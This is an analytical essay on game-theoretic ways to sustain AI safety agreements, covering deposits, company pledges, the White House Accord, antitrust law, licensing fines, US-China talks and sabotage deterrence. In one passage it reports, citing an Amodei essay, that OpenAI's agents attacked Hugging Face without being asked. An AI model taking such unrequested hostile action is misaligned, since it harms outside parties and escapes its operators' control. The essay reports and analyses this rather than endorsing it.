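A party could also pay a deposit that it would lose by cheating or leaving. This works much like backloading, except that the party gets back its own money rather than relying on a rival to pay it.

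Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues show in *Refundable Deposits* (2026) that deposits can stop cooperation from unravelling when everyone knows the end date. In each period, the players act, see what the others did, and then decide whether to pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. The intermediary returns all of a player's deposits at the end unless that player was the first to cheat or miss a payment. The first violation also ends cooperation.

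Salizzoni and colleagues prove that if a threat to stop cooperating would sustain cooperation with some margin in an endless game, these deposits can sustain the same cooperation in a game with a known end. The game must last long enough for players to build up sufficient deposits. Even without interest, small payments can add up at a limited cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying 1 a year never costs more than 10 in present value, but after 30 years the player has 30 to lose. Earlier proposals for climate treaties asked for the whole deposit at the start, which costs more because it ties up the money for longer.

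In the final year there is no future cooperation to lose, so the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from cheating. Before then, the remaining benefits of the agreement also discourage cheating. Without discounting, the condition is

**Deposit already paid ≥ gain from cheating now − benefits still to come**

Suppose a six-year agreement is worth 3 a year to a party, and the gain from cheating is 2 in the first year and doubles every year.

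| Year | Gain from cheating | Benefits in later years | Deposit needed by the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| 6 | 64 | 0 | 64 |

If the gain from cheating stayed at 8, a final deposit of 8 would be enough. If the gain keeps doubling, the party must deposit 64 to protect an agreement worth 18 in total, and 1,024 to protect a ten-year agreement worth 30. Salizzoni and colleagues' result also applies when the players' situation changes over time, but only if their possible gain from cheating has a limit.

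Since an honest party gets its money back, a deposit larger than the benefits can still make sense. But tying up money has a cost. If the deposits earn no interest and the discount factor is 0.9, the party in this example will build up a deposit of at most 55, so the six-year agreement fails. Paying interest would solve this.

### Who could hold the deposit

Before it pays the first 10, the party can expect 9 in benefits from the last three years, and it has to deposit 64 in total to get them. If it thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the intermediary will keep the money, its expected loss is 9.6, so it should leave instead.

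The intermediary must also be able to tell who cheated. If only half the violations are detected before it returns the money, the final deposit has to be 128 instead of 64.

Two companies in the same country could probably have a bank hold their deposits and rely on the courts. The United States and China would struggle to find anyone they both trusted to hold a deposit large enough to discourage leaving. Salizzoni and colleagues leave open who receives a forfeited deposit, but it should not go to the rival, which would then profit from a false accusation.

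Data centres in a third country could serve as a deposit, which the host country would seize if the developer broke the agreement. A developer that kept half its computing power there would automatically have more to lose as it grew. But chips lose value within a few years, and a cheater might copy a newly trained model before the host country seized the computers.

A fairly small deposit might be enough to keep two countries in an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's game, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would stay if it stood to lose a deposit worth about 9 percent of its payoff from the agreement. At a 90 percent chance, the deposit would have to be about 24 percent. The deposit deters a country from leaving only if losing it would still matter after the country won. A country that expected superintelligence to give it control over its rivals might also expect to take the money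 back.

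## AI companies' safety pledges as their markets grew

AI companies have so far promised safety without paying deposits or locking their chips. Since 2023, several leading developers have published policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Each developer writes its own policy and can change it at any time, so it risks losing only the trust of its staff, its customers and the governments that might regulate it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written clauses on when they would relax their rules. These clauses work as participation constraints because each describes a situation in which the company would rather not be bound.

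### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The policy ranks models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale inspired by the biosafety standards of American laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), an ASL-2 model may give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If a model reached ASL-3 before the extra protections were ready, Anthropic had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

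The promise faced a small test in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release new models, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for almost a week of testing, a decision he called painful, and the tests showed that the model was less capable than his staff had feared.

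In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened the policy further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

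Suppose Anthropic pauses for three months to build the missing safeguards, while a rival keeps developing at the speed Anthropic would have kept. A six-month lead would shrink to three months, and a one-month lead would become a two-month deficit. Under the new condition, Anthropic doesn't have to pause if it would lose first place by doing so. If every developer adopted the same condition, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when developers are under the most pressure to neglect safety.

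### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

A careful rival close behind would excuse Anthropic from pausing but would not trigger OpenAI's clause. OpenAI could lower its standards in response to a careless rival, even if OpenAI were far ahead. One careless developer could therefore lead every company with a similar clause to lower its standards.

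The clause might also deter other developers from skipping safeguards, since OpenAI could respond by relaxing its own and remove some of the advantage. The threat of a price war similarly discourages cartel members from undercutting one another, but a price war mainly hurts the firms, whereas lower safety standards would also endanger the public. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial interest in finding that they are not.

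### Whether growth changed the promises

Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current sales rate projected over a year) rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). It was above $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

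Growth on this scale makes any delay more expensive. If a three-month pause cost Anthropic a tenth of that quarter's sales, it would have lost $35 million at the March 2025 rate and about $1.6 billion at the July 2026 rate. Both companies loosened their promises while their revenue was rising fast, which fits this explanation.

The wording of the exemptions fits this explanation less well, because both companies made them depend on competitors rather than on the cost of a delay. Anthropic also accepted longer delays once it was bigger. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of the company, reports that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Because Anthropic had a lead, the delay is consistent with version 3.0.

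Anthropic's own explanation also concerns rivals. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what to do. Anthropic added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This argument would suit any company that wanted to keep selling, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive. Competition probably explains the clauses better than growth does, but a bigger market also gives a company more to lose to a competitor. There have been too few changes to the pledges to separate the two effects.

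### An offer to pause if others do

In the same essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. If two developers make this promise, both can pause or both can carry on without breaking it. For both to pause, one has to stop first, or a third party has to confirm that both have stopped.

Appeals to act together have achieved little without such a mechanism. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked every developer to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a later letter with a more modest request. In it, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, explaining that competition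 discourages each company from slowing down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without being asked to. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did.

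ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, backed Amodei's call too. But he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address dangers that arise inside a company before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

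Evaluators mainly help with the compliance constraint because, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, they can shorten the time before rivals learn of a secret advance. They also make leaving an agreement more visible, because a company that sent its evaluators home would have to explain why, though it would pay no fine. An evaluator may hesitate to report a company it depends on for income. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

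### The six-week delay

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps towards them. Anthropic would postpone the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects would continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

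WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equals about twelve weeks of progress in 2025.

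Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The best outside evidence for the delay is the share offering prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal penalties, which gave investors a reason to believe Anthropic that its safety policy could not provide. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something.

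Anthropic would lose little by leaving, since it could start training early and would give up only some credibility. Staying may not have hurt it much either. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to say how much the essay contributed.

Amodei believes reputation has more force than this suggests. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when Anthropic leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade if even the industry's best practices are inadequate. If Anthropic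 keeps its promises for the sake of its reputation, it has to stay near the front to benefit from that reputation, which makes a long pause harder.

In the essay, Amodei says Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, but he wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days at first. If a developer trained a major new model every six months, the 14-day wait would cover about 8 percent of the time and a 90-day wait about half. Amodei appears willing to accept a much stricter limit if his rivals have to accept it too.

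### A shared ceiling on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. UA.News reports that they want flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. A developer would have to show that it had controlled the risks at one capability level before moving to the next, starting with proof that humans could monitor and understand what the system was doing. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, so the proposal could remain useful as the companies that adopt it grow.

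OpenAI's proposal does not yet include a checkable safety specification. It would measure intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate the score differently. Suppose two models give the same overall probability to a passage, but one splits it into 200 pieces and the other into 100. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of 16, even though they predict the passage equally well. Developers would have to agree on a common test to use the score as a limit, and a model's ability to predict text is at best an indirect measure of how dangerous it is.

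Altman and Brockman want the whole industry to adopt common rules, but they don't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A developer that signed up and later left would therefore lose only its reputation for following the rules.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

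Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The companies also have much freedom in how they comply, because the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

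On 3 December the White House met the companies again and announced dates. By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would set up its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies would have minimum standards for those controls in place, and each would "aim to" have its board committee meet, CNA (2026) reported. The dates improve on the September text because they make it easier to notice if a company does nothing.

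A company that left would risk displeasing the president and might prompt legislation. Those risks may be enough to keep all six companies in the Accord, because checking their models, as they have promised to do, burdens them far less than slowing development would. The Accord would be much harder to sustain if an auditor told the leading company to stop a training run.

### Why a private pause could be illegal

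The arithmetic described earlier applies to both price-fixing cartels and safety agreements, and this resemblance also creates a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification. These normally include agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

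He applies the law to the plan Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing*. Under their plan, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Companies would face little legal risk if each decided for itself whether to stop, because a violation requires an agreement. A formal contract to stop would be risky. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's products.

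A written commitment, inspections and penalties for leaving make a pause self-enforcing, but they also help prove in an antitrust case that the competitors had an agreement. The companies might argue that the pause was needed for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where engineers claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders.

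Even a modest chance of losing an antitrust suit could stop a company from signing. In the two-developer example, A gained 4 a year from the agreement for six years, or 24 in total without discounting. A 10 percent chance of paying 240 in damages would cancel that gain. American courts can triple antitrust damages, so harm of 80 could lead to damages of 240.

Altman says that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption. He is probably right about letting evaluators in and about any pause OpenAI chooses alone. An agreement between companies to limit the speed of development is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

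### What a law would change

If Congress required developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A law would also make it less attractive for a company to abandon its safety commitments. A company can leave a voluntary pact and go on selling to American customers, but it could escape an American law only by giving up that market or breaking the law. Amodei favours regulation partly because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate. In the meantime, he wants developers to agree on voluntary standards because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

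Critics suspect a commercial motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would hold back its competitors. Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

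An economic argument supports the accusation regardless of anyone's sincerity. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies because only established ones could afford to comply. Anthropic's contract with Accenture shows how this could happen. It costs $200 million a year, which is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's reported revenue in July 2026 but would have been 14 percent of its revenue in March 2025.

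A fixed cost matters less to a company each year as it grows, which helps to keep it in an agreement. But the same cost may keep small developers out of a voluntary scheme, or put them out of business under a compulsory one. A law could exempt them until their models reached a dangerous level of capability. Amodei proposes regulating frontier companies, letting states set stricter rules, and keeping companies liable for the harm they cause. The last two provisions do not obviously favour Anthropic. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public.

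In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Amodei's own company is winning that competition, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself.

### Fines that deter cheating and joining

Governments could also offer a voluntary licence that gives developers benefits, such as public contracts, if they accept safety rules. A developer could take the licence and comply, take it and cheat in secret, or decline it.

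Let V be the value of the licence and C the cost of following the rules. A cheat gains an extra G, which includes the savings from ignoring the rules, less the cost of hiding it. The regulator fines a cheat an amount F with probability p, and by mistake fines an honest member the same amount with probability q. Complying is worth V − C − qF, cheating is worth V − C + G − pF, and staying out is worth 0. As long as p is larger than q, an honest developer will join and comply if

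**G / (p − q) ≤ F ≤ (V − C) / q**

The fine must be large enough to deter cheating (the compliance constraint) but small enough that honest members still want the licence (the participation constraint). Suppose the licence is worth 50 to a member, following the rules costs 20, and cheating gains 40 more than complying. If the regulator fines half of all cheats and 5 percent of honest members, the fine has to be between 89 and 600.

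| Fine | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27.5 | 45 | Joins and cheats |
| 200 | 20 | −30 | Joins and complies |
| 700 | −5 | −280 | Stays out |

A regulator that never fined honest developers by mistake could set the fine as high as it liked. If it does make mistakes, a larger fine deters cheating but also makes joining riskier for honest developers. Catching more cheats lowers the fine needed for deterrence without adding to that risk. Fining fewer honest members strengthens deterrence and also makes joining safer.

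The regulator's accuracy matters even more if the gain from cheating grows. In the next table, the gain starts at 40 and doubles every year, the value of the licence and the cost of the rules stay the same, and the regulator can reset the fine each year.

| Cheats fined | Honest members fined | Lowest fine that works in year 0 | Highest fine that works | Last year in which any fine works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
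| 50% | 5% | 89 | 600 | Year 2 |
| 90% | 5% | 47 | 600 | Year 3 |
| 50% | 1% | 82 | 3,000 | Year 5 |
| 90% | 9% | 49 | 333 | Year 2 |

Raising the share of cheats caught from 50 to 90 percent extends the scheme by one year, while reducing false alarms from 5 to 1 percent extends it by three. If the regulator catches more cheats only by treating more evidence as suspicious, so that false alarms rise in the same proportion, the scheme lasts no longer than before. Evaluators inside a company could be valuable mainly because they can tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

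A licence that became more valuable as the developer grew, such as access to a large market, would also help. If the licence's value, the cost of following the rules and the gain from cheating all doubled every year, the workable fines would double too, and the scheme would keep working indefinitely.

The licence may also be worth less when few developers hold one, since rivals outside the scheme can undercut its members. Suppose it is worth 50 when every leading developer has joined and proportionally less when fewer have. With a fine of 100, an honest member has costs of 25, so nobody wants to join until half of the developers have joined and the licence is worth 25.

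### Punishing only those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a related choice as a race between two developers for a large prize. Developing safely costs more and takes longer. A developer that ignores safety moves s times as fast as a safe one, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

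In this example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development but has a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster. The prize is worth 1 per unit of time to a lone developer moving at the safe speed, and the example leaves out the small payments along the way. If two developers both stay safe, they share the prize and get 0.5 each. If one switches to unsafe development, it wins and can expect 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. If both switch, each can expect 0.3. Both do better when both stay safe than when both switch, but each is tempted to switch because it would gain if the other stayed safe.

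With this speed advantage, the conflict exists when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers come to prefer safety without any rules, and below it they are collectively better off ignoring safety. For a speed advantage of s, the range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s).

In Han and colleagues' model, developers can sign a promise to develop safely, and only those who sign and then break it are punished. The punishment slows the offender down, and either the other developer or an outside institution can impose it. Developers copy the strategies that earn the most. Under these rules, safe development usually spreads where both developers benefit from it, and unsafe development survives where the risk is low. Punishing every unsafe developer would also suppress low-risk projects.

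In the model, signatories develop safely only when the other developer has also signed, so developers who refuse to sign can take risks freely but gain no advantage over them. This condition resembles OpenAI's clause, except that the other developer must have promised safety in advance. The punishment also has to be effective, because some developers sign and cheat if slowing down an offender slows the punisher almost as much.

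The developers in the model never grow. Its punishment is also hard to carry out in reality, because a company can't easily slow down a rival that has its own chips and customers, though a government or a chip supplier might. Growth could also raise s, which is how much faster development goes when safety is ignored, for instance if a careless developer let its AI design the next version while a careful one waited for tests. If ignoring safety tripled the speed of development, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 67 percent before the developers jointly preferred to be safe. At a risk of 60 percent, each would expect a payoff of 0.6 if both ignored safety and 0.5 if both respected it. These payoffs don't count the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

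## What rivals do when no agreement would last

Governments that cannot agree on lasting limits still have to deal with each other's progress. They can agree on something smaller, sign a short-term agreement and hope to renew it, threaten to disable a rival's project, restrain themselves, or try to win.

### Agreements that ask for very little

In September 2026 the United States and China began talks on AI that require almost nothing of either side. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) announced the talks on 21 September as part of wider trade consultations.

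After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that week, the White House said the two countries would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. Two months later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries scheduled the second round of talks for 27 November.

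Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

None of these steps limits how far or how fast either country may develop AI. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but the only specific one it describes is the military understanding. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentions that understanding. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that AI should remain under human control, but the excerpt from its account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. A fact sheet that the White House issued on its own does mention the dialogue and the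 channel.

The case for such thin agreements is that a party gains little by leaving. A country whose models are much better next year will find it no harder to answer a rival's calls. The talks may also make stronger agreements possible. Patell and Guest point out that diplomacy creates the relationships and channels that governments need to negotiate and monitor such agreements.

The military understanding may be harder to sustain, because waiting for a human will become a greater disadvantage as machines get faster. Suppose the understanding gives each country a benefit of 1 a year, and waiting causes a loss of 0.1 in the first year. If that loss doubles every year, each country would do better without the understanding after four years. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military already wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents.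 In September, the United States announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Countries also have a reason not to report accidents through the incident channel, because a report reveals a weakness in their models. A country will send an alert only if it expects the warning to prevent more harm than the disclosure causes.

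The main objection to thin agreements is that they leave the race unchanged. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that the United States had to stay ahead.

A slightly more demanding agreement could help countries tell military AI from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose one in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to use, for example, distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would join to gain government customers and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Those benefits would grow with a company's sales, which should help keep a growing company in the cartel. The standards would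 make military AI easier to observe but would not stop it from improving.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into a threat to that power's survival. Since AI projects are hard to protect, a state would expect a race for dominance to fail, and so would not try.

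This kind of deterrence needs no treaty and very little trust, because each state would carry out the threat in its own interest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose that governments make the threat more predictable by saying in advance how they would respond, keeping important AI facilities vulnerable, and possibly sharing control of off-switches. Both sides could then continue to develop AI at a similar pace.

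Growth can undermine the threat of sabotage. In a simple example, two states each get a payoff of 1 as long as neither tries for dominance. A state that achieves dominance gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If the rival disables the project, it keeps its 1 and the state that tried gets 0.5. Attempting sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 0.3, mainly because it might start a war. As the growing state gets better at protecting its project, sabotage becomes less likely to succeed.

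| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Growing state's payoff from going ahead | Rival's payoff from sabotage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.60 | Growing state holds back |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | Growing state is indifferent |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.30 | Growing state goes ahead and rival attacks |
| 40% | 2.00 | 0.10 | Growing state goes ahead and rival attacks |
| 20% | 3.00 | −0.10 | Growing state goes ahead and rival gives way |

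The rival's threat to attack stops deterring the growing state once the attack's chance of success falls below 80 percent. The rival would still attack at any chance above 30 percent, because doing nothing would leave it with 0. Between 30 and 80 percent, then, the threat fails and the rival attacks. A rival that sees its chances falling also has a reason to strike early, as in Powell's model of declining states.

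The danger depends on how much dominance is worth. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or block all retaliation. Suppose dominance is therefore worth only 1.5 and leaves the loser with 0.5. The rival would then give way if sabotage had less than a 60 percent chance of success. If the growing state expected an attack, it would hold back at any chance above 50 percent. There is then no chance of success at which the growing state would go ahead and the rival would attack. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so they may still attack if they wrongly expect it to defeat their nuclear deterrent.

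A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence is meant to keep the threat effective as one side grows. An international organisation would hold most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities. The organisation and every member state would each be able to monitor the work and stop it if it passed agreed limits. The other states could then still stop work on a growing state's new chips. The growing state would also have to defend against several states at once. If three states each had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5 percent.

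Giving more states the power to stop AI work also makes wrongful shutdowns more likely. If each of ten members had a 2 percent chance per year of stopping legitimate work, through error or to extract a concession, the chance of at least one such shutdown each year would be 18 percent. The arrangement could not cover research done on hidden chips, and more efficient training methods would make those chips more useful.

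The larger difficulty is getting the leading states to join. A state that expects to outgrow its rivals has little reason to place its chips where those rivals can switch them off. Under the proposal, countries behind the leaders, such as France and Britain, would form a coalition early and announce which developments they would act against. This might persuade a leader that still feared the coalition, but it adds little if the leader has already outgrown the coalition's ability to carry out the threat.

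### Limits that a leader places on itself

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if rivals feared that its lead in AI would let it destroy them as independent states. It could try to show that it would not use such an advantage. Patell and Guest call this restraint, and it would not require anyone else to sign anything. Even if the United States could win the war that followed a preventive attack, restraint would serve its interests by making such an attack less likely.

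American restraint might reassure a rival even if the rival remains uncertain of American intentions. Suppose the rival would lose 10 if the United States overpowered it, but 3 from a preventive war. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of being overpowered is above 30 percent. It sees an 80 percent chance that AI could give a country enough power to do this, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The combined probability is about 34 percent, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the chance of use to 50 percent, the combined probability falls to 28 percent and the rival waits.

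As the American lead grows, the rival becomes more certain that the advantage is possible and that the United States will have it. Once it is certain of both, the rival will wait only if it puts the chance of American aggression below 30 percent. The United States therefore has to make its restraint more convincing as it has more to gain from abandoning it.

Patell and Guest compare several ways to make a promise believable. One is a public commitment that would damage a government's reputation if it broke its word. If dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive government, it will break the promise unless it would lose more than 10 by doing so, so reputational damage of 4 won't stop it. Spending 4 in advance to prove good intentions works no better, because an aggressive government would spend that much to avoid a preventive attack and use its advantage later.

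Growth weakens these signals by raising the value of dominance. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government that really is restrained today is replaced by an aggressive one, or changes its mind once it has the power.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures for the near future. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could require consultation before a first strike and close gaps in its oversight of covert operations. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave. Patell and Guest expect any one of these to be inadequate but think that several together might reassure a rival that was already uncertain.

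The United States would reassure rivals more by removing its ability to attack than by promising not to use it. One option is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after it detects an attack. Another is a mechanism that disables important American systems if the United States strikes first. Rivals would have to trust the sensors and be sure that the United States had no unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Restrictions on AI models would also be hard to trust, because developers cannot yet make a model reliably refuse every dangerous request, and even a restricted model might help with ordinary research that later produced a weapon.

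Patell and Guest also suggest a deposit that the United States would lose if it attacked and that would grow with its economy. A third party could return the deposit some years after American AI reached an agreed level. This would give rivals a limited period of safety to catch up or negotiate new terms.

That period could be long enough to prevent a war, but this kind of unilateral restraint does not slow AI development, so the leader could keep every promise to its rivals and still lose control of the systems it built.

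### Racing without limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all of these forms of cooperation. They argue that the United States should deny advanced AI technology to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and develop its own as quickly as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg's strongest argument is that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government could let its own companies ignore the rules. China is also behind in AI models and chips, so a slowdown that bound everyone else would help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, which the other powers knew about but did not punish. AI would be even harder to inspect, since the same model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails or help design proteins without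 any visible change.

They are less convincing about the alternative, export controls. To show how poorly governments enforce technology controls, they cite a 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. This evidence weakens the case for relying on export controls as much as the case for trusting a treaty. The new American restrictions of November do cover chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. But Dodge and Hochberg expect Western control of the supply chain to last about ten years at most, even with strict enforcement. Bessent says China is already ordering few of the chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own.

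In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state racing to build superintelligence would endanger itself. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. These are the two assumptions people usually use to justify a race.

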